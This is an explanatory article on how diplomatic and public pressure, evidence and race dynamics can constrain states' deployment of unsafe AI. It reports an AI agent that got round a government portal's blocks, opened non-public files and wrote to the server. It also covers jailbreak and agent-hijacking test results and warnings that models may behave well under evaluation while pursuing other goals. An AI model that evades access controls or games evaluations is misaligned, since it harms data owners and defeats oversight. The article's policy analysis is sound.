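# Diplomatic and public pressure as a means of constraining unsafe AI deployment by states

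## What counts as pressure on a state's AI deployment

Governments use artificial intelligence in their armed forces, police and public services. Some also fund or allow the development of frontier systems, the most capable current models, whose failures can affect people in other countries. Voters, courts, suppliers, engineers and other governments apply diplomatic and public pressure when they use argument, publicity and diplomacy, without force, to try to get a government to delay, restrict or give up a system they consider unsafe.

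In 2022, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, described what he called the "rival AI deployment problem". In his scenario, a government has highly convincing evidence that a rival will probably (with odds over 75%) be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it sees this as a threat to its values or interests. Belfield considered three responses. The government can acquiesce, seek an agreement before deployment on when and how the rival will go ahead, or threaten coercive action, which for Belfield ranged from sanctions through clandestine operations to military strikes.

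Belfield argued for agreement largely by elimination. Acquiescence avoids a conflict, but it leaves the rival to deploy alone, perhaps with poor safety precautions, and great powers seldom accept a competitor gaining that kind of advantage. Coercion is attractive because one state can do it without anyone's consent, but it tends to delay a determined programme rather than end it, and each failed step invites a harsher one. His running example was Iran's nuclear programme, which drew sanctions, then threats of air strikes and the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked centrifuges.

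Belfield had in mind an agreement with two clauses. The first would bar deployment until the developer could prove the system aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended. The second would limit how the system could be used, since a state might object just as strongly to an aligned system that served a hostile ideology. He called such an agreement only the "least-bad" option and was unsure whether a deploying state could ever make its promises credible to other states.

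### Which of his assumptions still hold

To sharpen the problem, Belfield assumed that a single system would arrive suddenly, though he said he found gradual progress more plausible. Progress has been gradual. In September 2026, OpenAI halted training of its latest models for the second time in three months and said it expected to do so again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Governments therefore face a series of smaller decisions instead of one large one. This probably helps those who apply pressure, because they get more than one attempt and can use evidence from the last system when arguing about the next.

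Belfield also put states in charge of development. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that companies currently have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI in the United States. Belfield had moved some way towards this view in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), where he wrote that international governance could concentrate on five to ten very large companies. This shift from states to companies matters less if foreign governments ignore it. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts who discussed AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

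The assumption that a state knows its rival's programme well has held up worst. Belfield doubted it from the start, recalling that Western intelligence missed the Soviet biological weapons programme and that the United States overcounted Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026 President Trump put the American lead over China at a year at least, perhaps a year and a half, and said "some people" put it at two. That estimate is too loose to satisfy Belfield's opening condition. Even a friendly government can know little about a system that has already reached its own computers, as Australia found that same month.

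Belfield assumed that states would worry about a rival's AI deployment, though he conceded that almost no policymaker did in 2022. That assumption fits better now that heads of government raise the subject at the United Nations.

### Between acquiescence and coercion

*Pressure* is an attempt to change a government's decision, without force or sabotage, by changing its beliefs or worsening the political and diplomatic consequences of that decision. *Coercion* is the threat or infliction of material damage for the same purpose, from broad sanctions to sabotage and attack. An agreement is an outcome in which the deploying state accepts an obligation, and pressure often gets that state to negotiate. Belfield's scheme gives pressure too little weight. He classed attempts to persuade or cajole the deployer under acquiescence, as roughly what would be left to countries without great-power means.

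A recent example is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which he launched with Norway's prime minister on 21 September. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. They asked developers for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluations, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards and convene governments once AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes, the text is not binding and leaves the thresholds undefined, and neither the United States nor China signed it. The call makes no threats, but it goes beyond acquiescence because it can make refusal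 more awkward and give future negotiators an agenda.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea that capable states would threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that looked like an imminent danger to their survival. Proponents call this arrangement, which is the current form of coercion, Mutually Assured AI Malfunction. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates two claims that are often confused in this debate: a prediction that such threats will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone, and a recommendation that well-meaning people should try to bring that standoff about because it would let both powers advance slowly and safely.

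The prediction makes it hard to study pressure by itself. If it is right, every diplomatic protest from a major power carries the possibility of an attack, and a government that gives way may be responding to that possibility rather than to the protest. A stronger claim is that states sign agreements of this kind only because they fear the alternative. A definition can sort actions by what the pressing side does or threatens, but it can't determine how much of the effect comes from the protest and how much from the background threat, which researchers have to look for in each case.

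Targeted sanctions and export controls are borderline cases. Belfield counted them as coercion, and in 2022 he sketched "digital sanctions" under which the US government would make cloud companies refuse service to a rival's firms. The US adopted something close to this in November 2026, when the Commerce Department extended its controls on advanced chips from shipments to remote use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of chip capacity. Operators who already provide more than that have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to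 Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

US controls on chip exports to China are mostly denial rather than pressure over unsafe AI. They take capability away from a rival, and no decision in Beijing about testing or safeguards would lift them. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* recounts that American officials introduced the first of these controls in October 2022 to keep China from acquiring chips that could further its military modernisation.

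Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states with a certified regime for regulating frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. A government denied these chips could then gain access by changing the conduct in dispute. Whether a trade measure counts as pressure or coercion therefore depends on whether it carries a safety condition that the target can meet, and whether the damage is largely limited to the deployment at issue. A narrow measure with such a condition still counts as pressure, though it is close to coercion. A measure meant to hurt a whole economy until its government yields is coercion, even if the demand is reasonable.

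Governments under pressure may not care about these distinctions. The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the November rule. Three days after the rule's release, Xi Jinping nonetheless asked Trump to work with him on keeping AI under human control. Trump had responded to earlier Chinese talk of AI safety by saying "they want to stop our progress", so each side suspects the other's motives.

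### Three kinds of state deployment

*State deployment* means a government using an AI system, or backing or permitting one whose effects reach beyond its developer. Different people can influence each of these activities.

The simplest case is a government using AI itself. The Pentagon has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which Patell and Guest cite as evidence of its interest in military AI. A ministry decides whether to deploy, so those best placed to press it are the ones it depends on: the legislators who vote its budget, the courts, its own staff, and companies that can decline to sell to it. Other governments can also apply pressure, usually by proposing limits that would bind both sides. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should always take part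 in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this alongside the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi speaks only of AI in general staying under human control. The difference between the two accounts is a reason not to rely on Bessent's.

A state can also back a frontier project of its own. In the best-developed proposal, Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies pool their largest training runs in a joint public–private partnership, partly because such runs may soon cost tens of billions of dollars. Allies in such a project could exert strong pressure because they would supply money and legitimacy. Makers of specialised equipment could too, because many steps in producing advanced chips depend on only one to three companies worldwide. A secret national project would exclude most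 of these parties. Its rivals could still apply pressure, but they would have the most reason to fear the project and the least reason to limit themselves to protest.

The third kind is permission, and most of the disputes of 2026 have been about it. Private firms build the systems with the government's permission, which it can withdraw. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from its two newest systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching both systems off for all customers. Because a government can withdraw permission within an afternoon, allowing a system to operate is a real decision, and outsiders can reasonably hold the government to account for it.

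People who want to slow AI deployment can press either the government or the companies. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) reported that in July 2026 employees of AI companies petitioned the US government to bring about an industry slowdown, which counts as pressure on a state. Lawmakers and technical experts have also pressed the companies directly, and OpenAI's pause in September came amid such demands. The pause does not count as successful pressure on a government, because Trump said the same weekend that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and a company that pauses voluntarily can resume when it chooses.

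### From evidence to decision

An *unsafe deployment* is one with a substantial risk of serious harm that available testing or safeguards have not reduced. Someone has to produce evidence of this risk and disclose it before pressure can begin. Pressure at home and abroad is followed by assurances between the parties, and finally by the state's decision to deploy, delay, restrict or abandon the system.

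Australia's experience illustrates the early steps. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, was researching public spending on medicine when a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked it. The agent got round the blocks, opened non-public files and wrote its own files to the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave this account in *Press conference* (2026) and said that investigators had so far found no sign that the agent had reached anyone's personal details. A non-catastrophic event like this can serve as a *warning shot* if it shows governments and the public a larger future danger.

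The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, when it emailed a public mailbox. Albanese made the breach public two weeks later but said that anything bearing on national security would stay confidential. He faced a mild form of the *disclosure dilemma*, the choice between revealing evidence to make an accusation credible and hiding it to protect its source.

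Albanese had complained to OpenAI's chief executive before he went public. At the press conference he announced a taskforce, and his government used the case to support the leaders' joint call. Because Albanese named a company rather than a government, none of this was *naming and shaming* in the strict sense, which means publicly identifying a government's conduct as a breach of a norm in order to damage its reputation. If he had accused the US government of negligence, he might have achieved more, or he might have met *backlash*, in which a government or its public hardens its position because outsiders criticised it.

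The deploying state may offer a *safety assurance*, a claim that its system is safe or limited in use, with whatever evidence supports it. Those applying the pressure may have to offer a *coercive assurance*, a promise that the state will not be punished or exploited for complying. *Verification* means that someone other than the deploying state checks whether a commitment is being kept. A *confidence-building measure* is an agreed practice that reduces misreading between states without limiting what they can build. One example is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026.

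In the Fable 5 affair, pressure led to a decision, though the government applied it and a company gave way. The evidence was a reported method for bypassing the model's safeguards, which *Anthropic znovu zpřístupnil Fable a Mythos*, from the Czech technology news site Lupa.cz, traces to experts at Amazon. Anthropic disputed the weight of this evidence and said that other public models could find the same software flaws. It still added safeguards and agreed to give officials early access to future models, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. The Australian complaint has produced no such result in the United States. In November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump said that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

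## How pressure can change a government's decision to deploy

A government that learns its system is dangerous still has to weigh the danger against what it would lose by waiting, including what a rival might do in the meantime. The rule below makes that comparison explicit, using invented numbers for illustration. It does not come from any of the published models discussed after it.

### A simple decision rule

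Suppose a government can deploy a system now or after further safety work. Deploying now has an expected loss of pD + K, where p is the government's estimate of the chance of disaster, D is the loss if disaster occurs, and K is the political damage from going ahead over objections at home and abroad.

Waiting costs the government a benefit, G. There is also a chance r that a rival deploys first, at the same risk p. The government then faces the rival's disaster and suffers a further loss, F, from being second. If the rival holds off, the government deploys its own system later, at a lower risk p′. Waiting therefore costs G + r(pD + F) + (1 − r)p′D, and the government delays if that is less than the cost of deploying now. Rearranged, the condition is:

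(1 − r)(p − p′)D + K > G + rF

The left side is what the government saves by waiting, and the right side is what it gives up. The rule depends heavily on the assumption that deploying first stops the rival from deploying, so that the government's own risk replaces the rival's instead of adding to it.

Let p = 0.04, p′ = 0.01, D = 500, K = 5, G = 5, r = 0.5 and F = 40, in arbitrary units. The left side is 0.5 × 0.03 × 500 + 5, or 12.5. The right side is 5 + 0.5 × 40, or 25, so the government deploys. The table shows what happens when pressure changes only some of these numbers.

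| What changes | Left side | Right side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 | 25 | Deploy |
| Evidence raises p to 0.10 | 27.5 | 25 | Delay |
| Protest raises K to 20 | 27.5 | 25 | Delay |
| Assurance cuts r to 0.1 | 18.5 | 9 | Delay |
| Evidence raises p to 0.10 and F to 100 | 27.5 | 55 | Deploy |

Evidence, protest or assurance alone can produce a delay. From the starting position, the government changes its mind if p rises above 0.09, K rises above 17.5 or r falls below about 0.27. Assurance has the largest effect in this example because r affects both sides. When the rival is less likely to move, safety work is more worthwhile and coming second is less of a worry. Assurance also increases the effect of evidence. Each percentage point added to p adds 2.5 to the left side when r is 0.5, and 4.5 when r is 0.1.

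Evidence of danger gives a government reason to delay only if safety work can reduce the danger. If the government concludes from tests that p is 0.10 and that more work would not lower it, the left side falls to 5 and the government deploys. The rule leaves out the option of abandoning the system. A critic who can name a specific fix therefore makes a better case for waiting than one who says the system can't be made safer.

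K is a net figure. Backlash can leave it lower after a protest from abroad than before, and could even push it below zero.

### When evidence of danger also reveals power

In the last row of the table, the evidence that frightens the government also gives it a reason to want the system. This is probably common. The reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards caused alarm because it could let people use the model to find software flaws, and any intelligence service would like a tool that does that.

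With p at 0.10, the government goes back to deploying once F passes 45, only an eighth above its starting value. With F at 100, it would deploy unless it put the chance of disaster above 21%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same possibility, that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

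The idea that information can make a race more dangerous goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is one minus its safety level. The model also includes enmity, a measure of how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

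In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), falling to zero once μ reaches en. Here μ is how much capability counts relative to safety, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. With μ at 1, two fully hostile teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five have an 80% chance. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance to zero. Letting two hostile teams see each other's capabilities raises it from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Ignorance is safest in every case, but where enmity is low and capability counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

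*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reaches a more mixed result for states racing to use a dangerous military technology. States that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find they are close. On balance, its model favours open information over each state knowing only its own position.

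*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that learn during the race. In each period, a state can wait or deploy, and it can choose between versions of the technology. More capable versions are more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. Enmity between the states either increases the risk or has no effect. A state too far behind to catch up tends to give up, but a hostile state within reach of the leader will take greater risks. If it catches up, the shared risk falls. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern, though only in an idealised game. Campaigners usually put pressure on the leading state, which may be the less reckless of the two.

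Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one of their examples, where enmity is fairly low, both states deploy the most powerful version they have whenever a single attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between roughly 17% and 20%, the lagging state can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. This supports the common view that evidence of danger restrains governments, at least when they aren't bitter enemies. It also means that modest safety work may reassure a government enough to deploy something more powerful than it otherwise would.

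### When a rival is expected to deploy anyway

As r approaches 1, the first term of the rule approaches zero. When r is 0.9, raising p from 0.04 to 0.10 increases the left side only from 6.5 to 9.5, while the right side is 41. When r is 1, the government compares only K with G + F, or 5 with 45. It believes the disaster is equally likely whether it deploys or waits, so the evidence gives it no reason to wait.

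Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a full model on this idea. Two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every human cognitive task. The AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy, and it is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the state that deployed it keeps most of the value and the rival gets a share S. If it is not, both states lose D. The payoffs are:

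- Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys once the first payoff exceeds the second. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both and cancels, so the state deploys when V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. A state that considered only whether deployment was worth the risk would wait until the first payoff was above zero. Tan calls the range of values between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because a state there deploys even though it expects to lose from deploying.

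Suppose I is 10, π is 0.9, D is 500 and the loser gets nothing. The state deploys once the AGI is worth about 11, even though the gamble is not worthwhile until the AGI is worth about 67. Doubling D raises the second threshold to about 122 but does not change the first.

Tan concludes that a warning shot would not slow the race by itself. It might convince both governments that D is larger than they had thought, but neither would change its plans. It would help only if it were bad enough to make governments change the payoffs, for instance by requiring a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit works because only the side that deploys can lose it, so it does not cancel out of the decision. The same is true of K, the political penalty in the simple rule, which still counts in full even when a rival seems certain to deploy.

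#### How a warning can speed up a race

Evidence of danger can also make a government hurry to deploy. In Tan's model, a state that thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's sees an extra benefit in deploying first. This benefit equals the harm from a disaster, D, multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities, so it grows with the size of the disaster the state fears. If the state believes its own AGI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 85%, the benefit is 25 when D is 500. That exceeds the cost of 10, so the state would deploy even if the AGI were worth nothing to it.

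The simple rule gives the same result if the rival's system also carries a risk. Suppose the government's p is still 0.04, but the government believes the rival's system carries a risk of 0.10. The left side falls from 12.5 to −2.5, and a larger D lowers it further. An official who publicises a rival's carelessness to restrain it may therefore give hawks at home an argument for going faster. The effect is strongest in people who sincerely fear a catastrophe and trust their own engineers.

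#### Does it depend on winner-takes-all?

Tan argues that warning shots fail because the race is winner-takes-all. Tan sets S close to zero in the model, reasoning that the first AGI would improve itself rapidly and let its owner dominate the other state in every domain.

The algebra doesn't quite support that diagnosis, because D cancels at any value of S. A larger share for the loser helpfully raises the value at which states deploy, but evidence of danger still doesn't affect that threshold. The share would also have to be large. With the numbers above, the loser would need about 45% of the value before the suicide region closed. Evidence has no effect because the model assumes that if this state waits, its rival will deploy at once and just as dangerously. Tan acknowledges this assumption, and treats the rival's acceleration as the default because the race is already under way.

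The winner of an AI race might take everything if it built an AGI that improved itself within weeks, but this is uncertain. No country has done so with the systems that governments have dealt with so far, and China is still competing despite the lead that President Trump claims for the United States. A country with the second-best police tool or battlefield drone is at a disadvantage, but it is unlikely to lose its independence as a result.

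With ordinary systems of that kind, deploying first also often fails to stop a rival from deploying. One army's faulty drones do not stop another army from fielding its own, and a defective police system harms the citizens of the country that uses it. If the rival's decision does not depend on the government's, the risk from the rival's system is the same either way and drops out of the comparison. The condition for delay becomes (p − p′)D + K > G + rF. With p at 0.10, the left side is now 50. The right side is 45 if the government is sure the rival will deploy, so it delays even then. Evidence ought to carry more weight in most decisions about military and police AI than it does in models of a race to AGI.

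### When danger makes a pause worthwhile

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest alone could lead two states to stop developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant work. In their model, each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and takes no such risk. A state that races against one that pauses is more likely to win. They express the harm from losing control, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

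The formulas give thresholds for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about how capability turns into victory (0.1 on the paper's scale). Both states race if C is below about 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if C is above about 8.9. Between those values, each state prefers to do what it expects the other to do. Evidence of danger can bring two governments into this middle range, but they then need some reason to trust each other. Reducing the winner's advantage by 30% lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9.

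So danger matters here even when the winner takes everything, which seems to contradict Tan. The results differ because a state that waits can still win here, but not in Tan's account. In the example with equal states, a state that pauses while its rival races has about an 18% chance of winning, and therefore of preventing a catastrophe. A government has a reason to listen to evidence of danger only if it thinks its restraint might change the outcome.

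If one state is far enough ahead, it will pause at any level of C, because it is likely to win anyway. But the lagging state may see that pause as its best chance to catch up. With a lead of 0.3 on the paper's scale, the lagging state keeps racing until C is nearly 4. A campaign that persuades only the leader could therefore help its rival overtake it, as opponents of such campaigns warn.

The model comes from a preprint, and its evidence is less developed than its mathematics. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers. To show that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024. These show concern, but not how much of a lead any government would give up. Two of them also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge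 that the model treats each country as one rational actor, although a ruling party is also trying to stay in office. Much of K and G would come before the next election, while D may come after it.

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh also find that enough danger can restrain competitors. They model firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows that when the danger is small compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the danger is large, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop in time. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes, and they certainly will if each strongly suspects that the other is the kind of firm that never stops.

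The companion paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models players who can slow down and speed up again. Of the two strategies it compares, racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, and restraint is the only one when the danger is high. Either can persist in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when a developer can temporarily hide its progress, because it can build a larger lead before the other side reacts. Both papers give a reason to show evidence of danger to both governments at the same time. Evidence that reaches only one government raises p there but doesn't change r. Evidence that both accept can also lower r, because each has reason to think the other is frightened too.

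In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies moving from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. In the model, they take 18 months when racing and 69 months under a common limit on research. They race faster because each wants the commercial prize and each ignores the danger it creates for the others. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and the common limit in the high-risk case, and 69% in the low-risk case. These percentages are illustrative, because the contest accounts for less of the gap if the other force is removed first, and because Gan fitted the contest's strength to an assumed racing speed. Restraint by a single company achieves much less than a common rule because the others slow down only partially.

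If the same holds for states, pressure that only publicises the danger does not change the larger part of the incentive, and reducing F may have more effect than raising p. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes one way to reduce F, in which the leading state shares other technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The table below matches forms of pressure to the terms of the simple rule.

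| Term | Pressure that acts on it | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| p, the believed risk of deploying now | Test results, incident reports, disclosures by staff | Favours delay, but less as r rises; may raise F if it reveals a powerful system |
| p′, the risk after safety work | Proposals for a specific fix or further test | Favours delay by making the wait worthwhile |
| D, the cost of disaster | Warning shots, campaigns that show who would be harmed | Favours delay, unless the government thinks its rival is much more dangerous |
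| K, the political cost of deploying | Votes, lawsuits, refusals by staff or suppliers, naming and shaming | Favours delay even when r is close to 1; backlash can reverse it |
| G, the benefit lost by waiting | Offers of a tested substitute in the meantime | Makes delay cheaper |
| r, the chance that a rival goes first | Reciprocal promises of restraint, with verification | Favours delay on both sides of the rule and strengthens evidence |
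| F, the loss from being second | Offers to share benefits or other discoveries | Makes delay cheaper, most of all when r is high |

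## Finding and disclosing evidence of unsafe AI

Evidence raises a government's estimate of the chance of disaster only if officials believe it. Whether they believe it depends largely on who gathered it and whether anyone else can check it. A government that wants to deploy an AI system will look for reasons to doubt warnings about it, and can find at least one in most kinds of evidence about AI.

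### Evidence about a company and evidence about a state

Most of the public evidence so far shows that a private company's model has a dangerous ability or weak safeguards, or that it has already done damage. Anyone accusing a state must also show that the government uses, backs or permits the system, and that officials knew of the danger or could have found out. A test of a Chinese company's model doesn't show that the Chinese army uses it, and a security failure at an American company doesn't show that the US government approved the practice behind it.

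Unsafe AI is easiest to link to a state when the government keeps permitting a private system after its failure has become public, and hardest when a ministry builds the system in secret. Peter Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that states which keep inspectors out of military data centres may also refuse them access to classified AI research. Even a state with no secret programme can't prove that to its rivals.

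### Insiders, leaks and intelligence

Unlike outside tests, insiders can reveal what officials knew and which warnings they overruled. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published six intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system they said used machine learning to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army relied on it despite knowing that about one in ten of its identifications was wrong. The army replied that it did not use AI to identify militants and that the system was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Nobody outside could inspect the software, so the public had to weigh the word of anonymous witnesses against that of an army with an interest in denying the story.

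Documents and photographs are stronger evidence than a leaker's word alone, because experts can examine them. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave photographs of it to the Sunday Times, which asked nuclear scientists to check them before it published the story. But a government can refuse to discuss even a credible leak instead of rebutting it. Israel jailed Vanunu for 18 years and has still never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

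The equivalent for AI might be an internal risk assessment, or a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Weights would be better proof because anyone who had them could run the model and test it. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. But publishing the weights would also release the dangerous system, so it would be better for an insider to take them to a laboratory that can keep them secure.

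Intelligence agencies can sometimes find a programme that no insider has exposed. Satellites can show a new data centre and its power supply, and intercepted messages may reveal its purpose. Smuggled chips are harder to find because, as Barnett notes, they may not appear in the financial and supply records that investigators normally follow. He thinks people may be easier to track. Few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. Their disappearance would show that a project existed, but not whether it was safe.

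Usually only allied agencies can check intelligence, and the accused government can say it was fabricated. Such denials have sounded more plausible since 2003, when the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which later searches failed to find.

### Tests and incidents

Independent testing shows what a system does under known conditions, and anyone with the same system can repeat the test. The accused can reply that the testers used an old version, removed the safeguards or made requests that no real user would make. Failing a test is stronger evidence than passing one. Participants at a London meeting in December 2025 warned that a model can behave well under evaluation while pursuing other goals (The Future Society, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*). A government therefore can't show that its system is safe just by publishing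 a good result.

Outsiders rarely have a copy of a state's own system. One exception came in 2019, when Human Rights Watch obtained a phone app that police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang used for mass surveillance, and had a security firm reverse-engineer it. The code showed what information officers had to record and some of the behaviour they had to treat as suspicious. The researchers had no access to the central system that analysed those records, so they could say much more about its purpose than its accuracy.

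Incidents are the hardest evidence to dismiss as hypothetical. The victim and the developer often hold separate records, which investigators can compare. The accused can still claim that the event was an accident and that it has since fixed the problem. It may also say nothing for weeks, as in the Medicare breach, and the victim's records may be incomplete by then.

Some harms never produce a clear incident. People at the London meeting noted how hard it is to prove that an AI system caused a particular psychological injury, because the effects are often delayed and vary from person to person. Several argued that governments may never address these harms if they wait for the "quantifiable evidence" that industry demands.

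### The US government's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or sets of test problems, some public and some private.

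The largest differences were in security. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, which words requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In simulation, some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. The difference was smaller in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more of the problems.

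These results show that models from DeepSeek, a private company, were easy to misuse, but not that the Chinese government had deployed them. The finding most relevant to the government was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did, which is a concern about propaganda more than safety.

The US government presented the evaluation as a victory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful, describing the results as preliminary and saying that its measurements had known methodological limitations, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

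#### The objection that a rival was the judge

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford called the evaluation a political attack disguised as science. Hartford makes AI models without the usual safeguards, so he has a stake in the argument too. He objected that outsiders could not repeat the private benchmarks, that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias, and that it had left out other open models, whose weights anyone can download. He was partly wrong about open models, since CAISI had included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which he called very easy to jailbreak. He also spent much of the essay rebutting a claim about hidden backdoors that is not in CAISI's announcement.

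His point about private benchmarks is better. Keeping the problems secret stops developers from training their models on the answers, but it also requires critics to trust the examiner. Many of them won't trust an examiner who works for a rival government that says it wants to dominate the industry.

CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro addresses some of these concerns. CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, compared with the roughly two months implied by DeepSeek's figures. But it also found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found the American model cheaper. Because CAISI reported results that favoured a rival,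 its unfavourable findings deserve more trust.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also reported mixed results. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open model at its release, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. However, the model refused none of the ten tasks that involved building attacks on software, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and acknowledged that Z.ai's hosted service might give different results. Z.ai could cite this in its defence, but the argument would be weak because people who host an open model themselves can remove its safeguards.

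The United States tested the next model, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes noted that the network had no active defenders and that they had estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. Britain's participation makes the result more credible, though Beijing is unlikely to consider a close American ally neutral.

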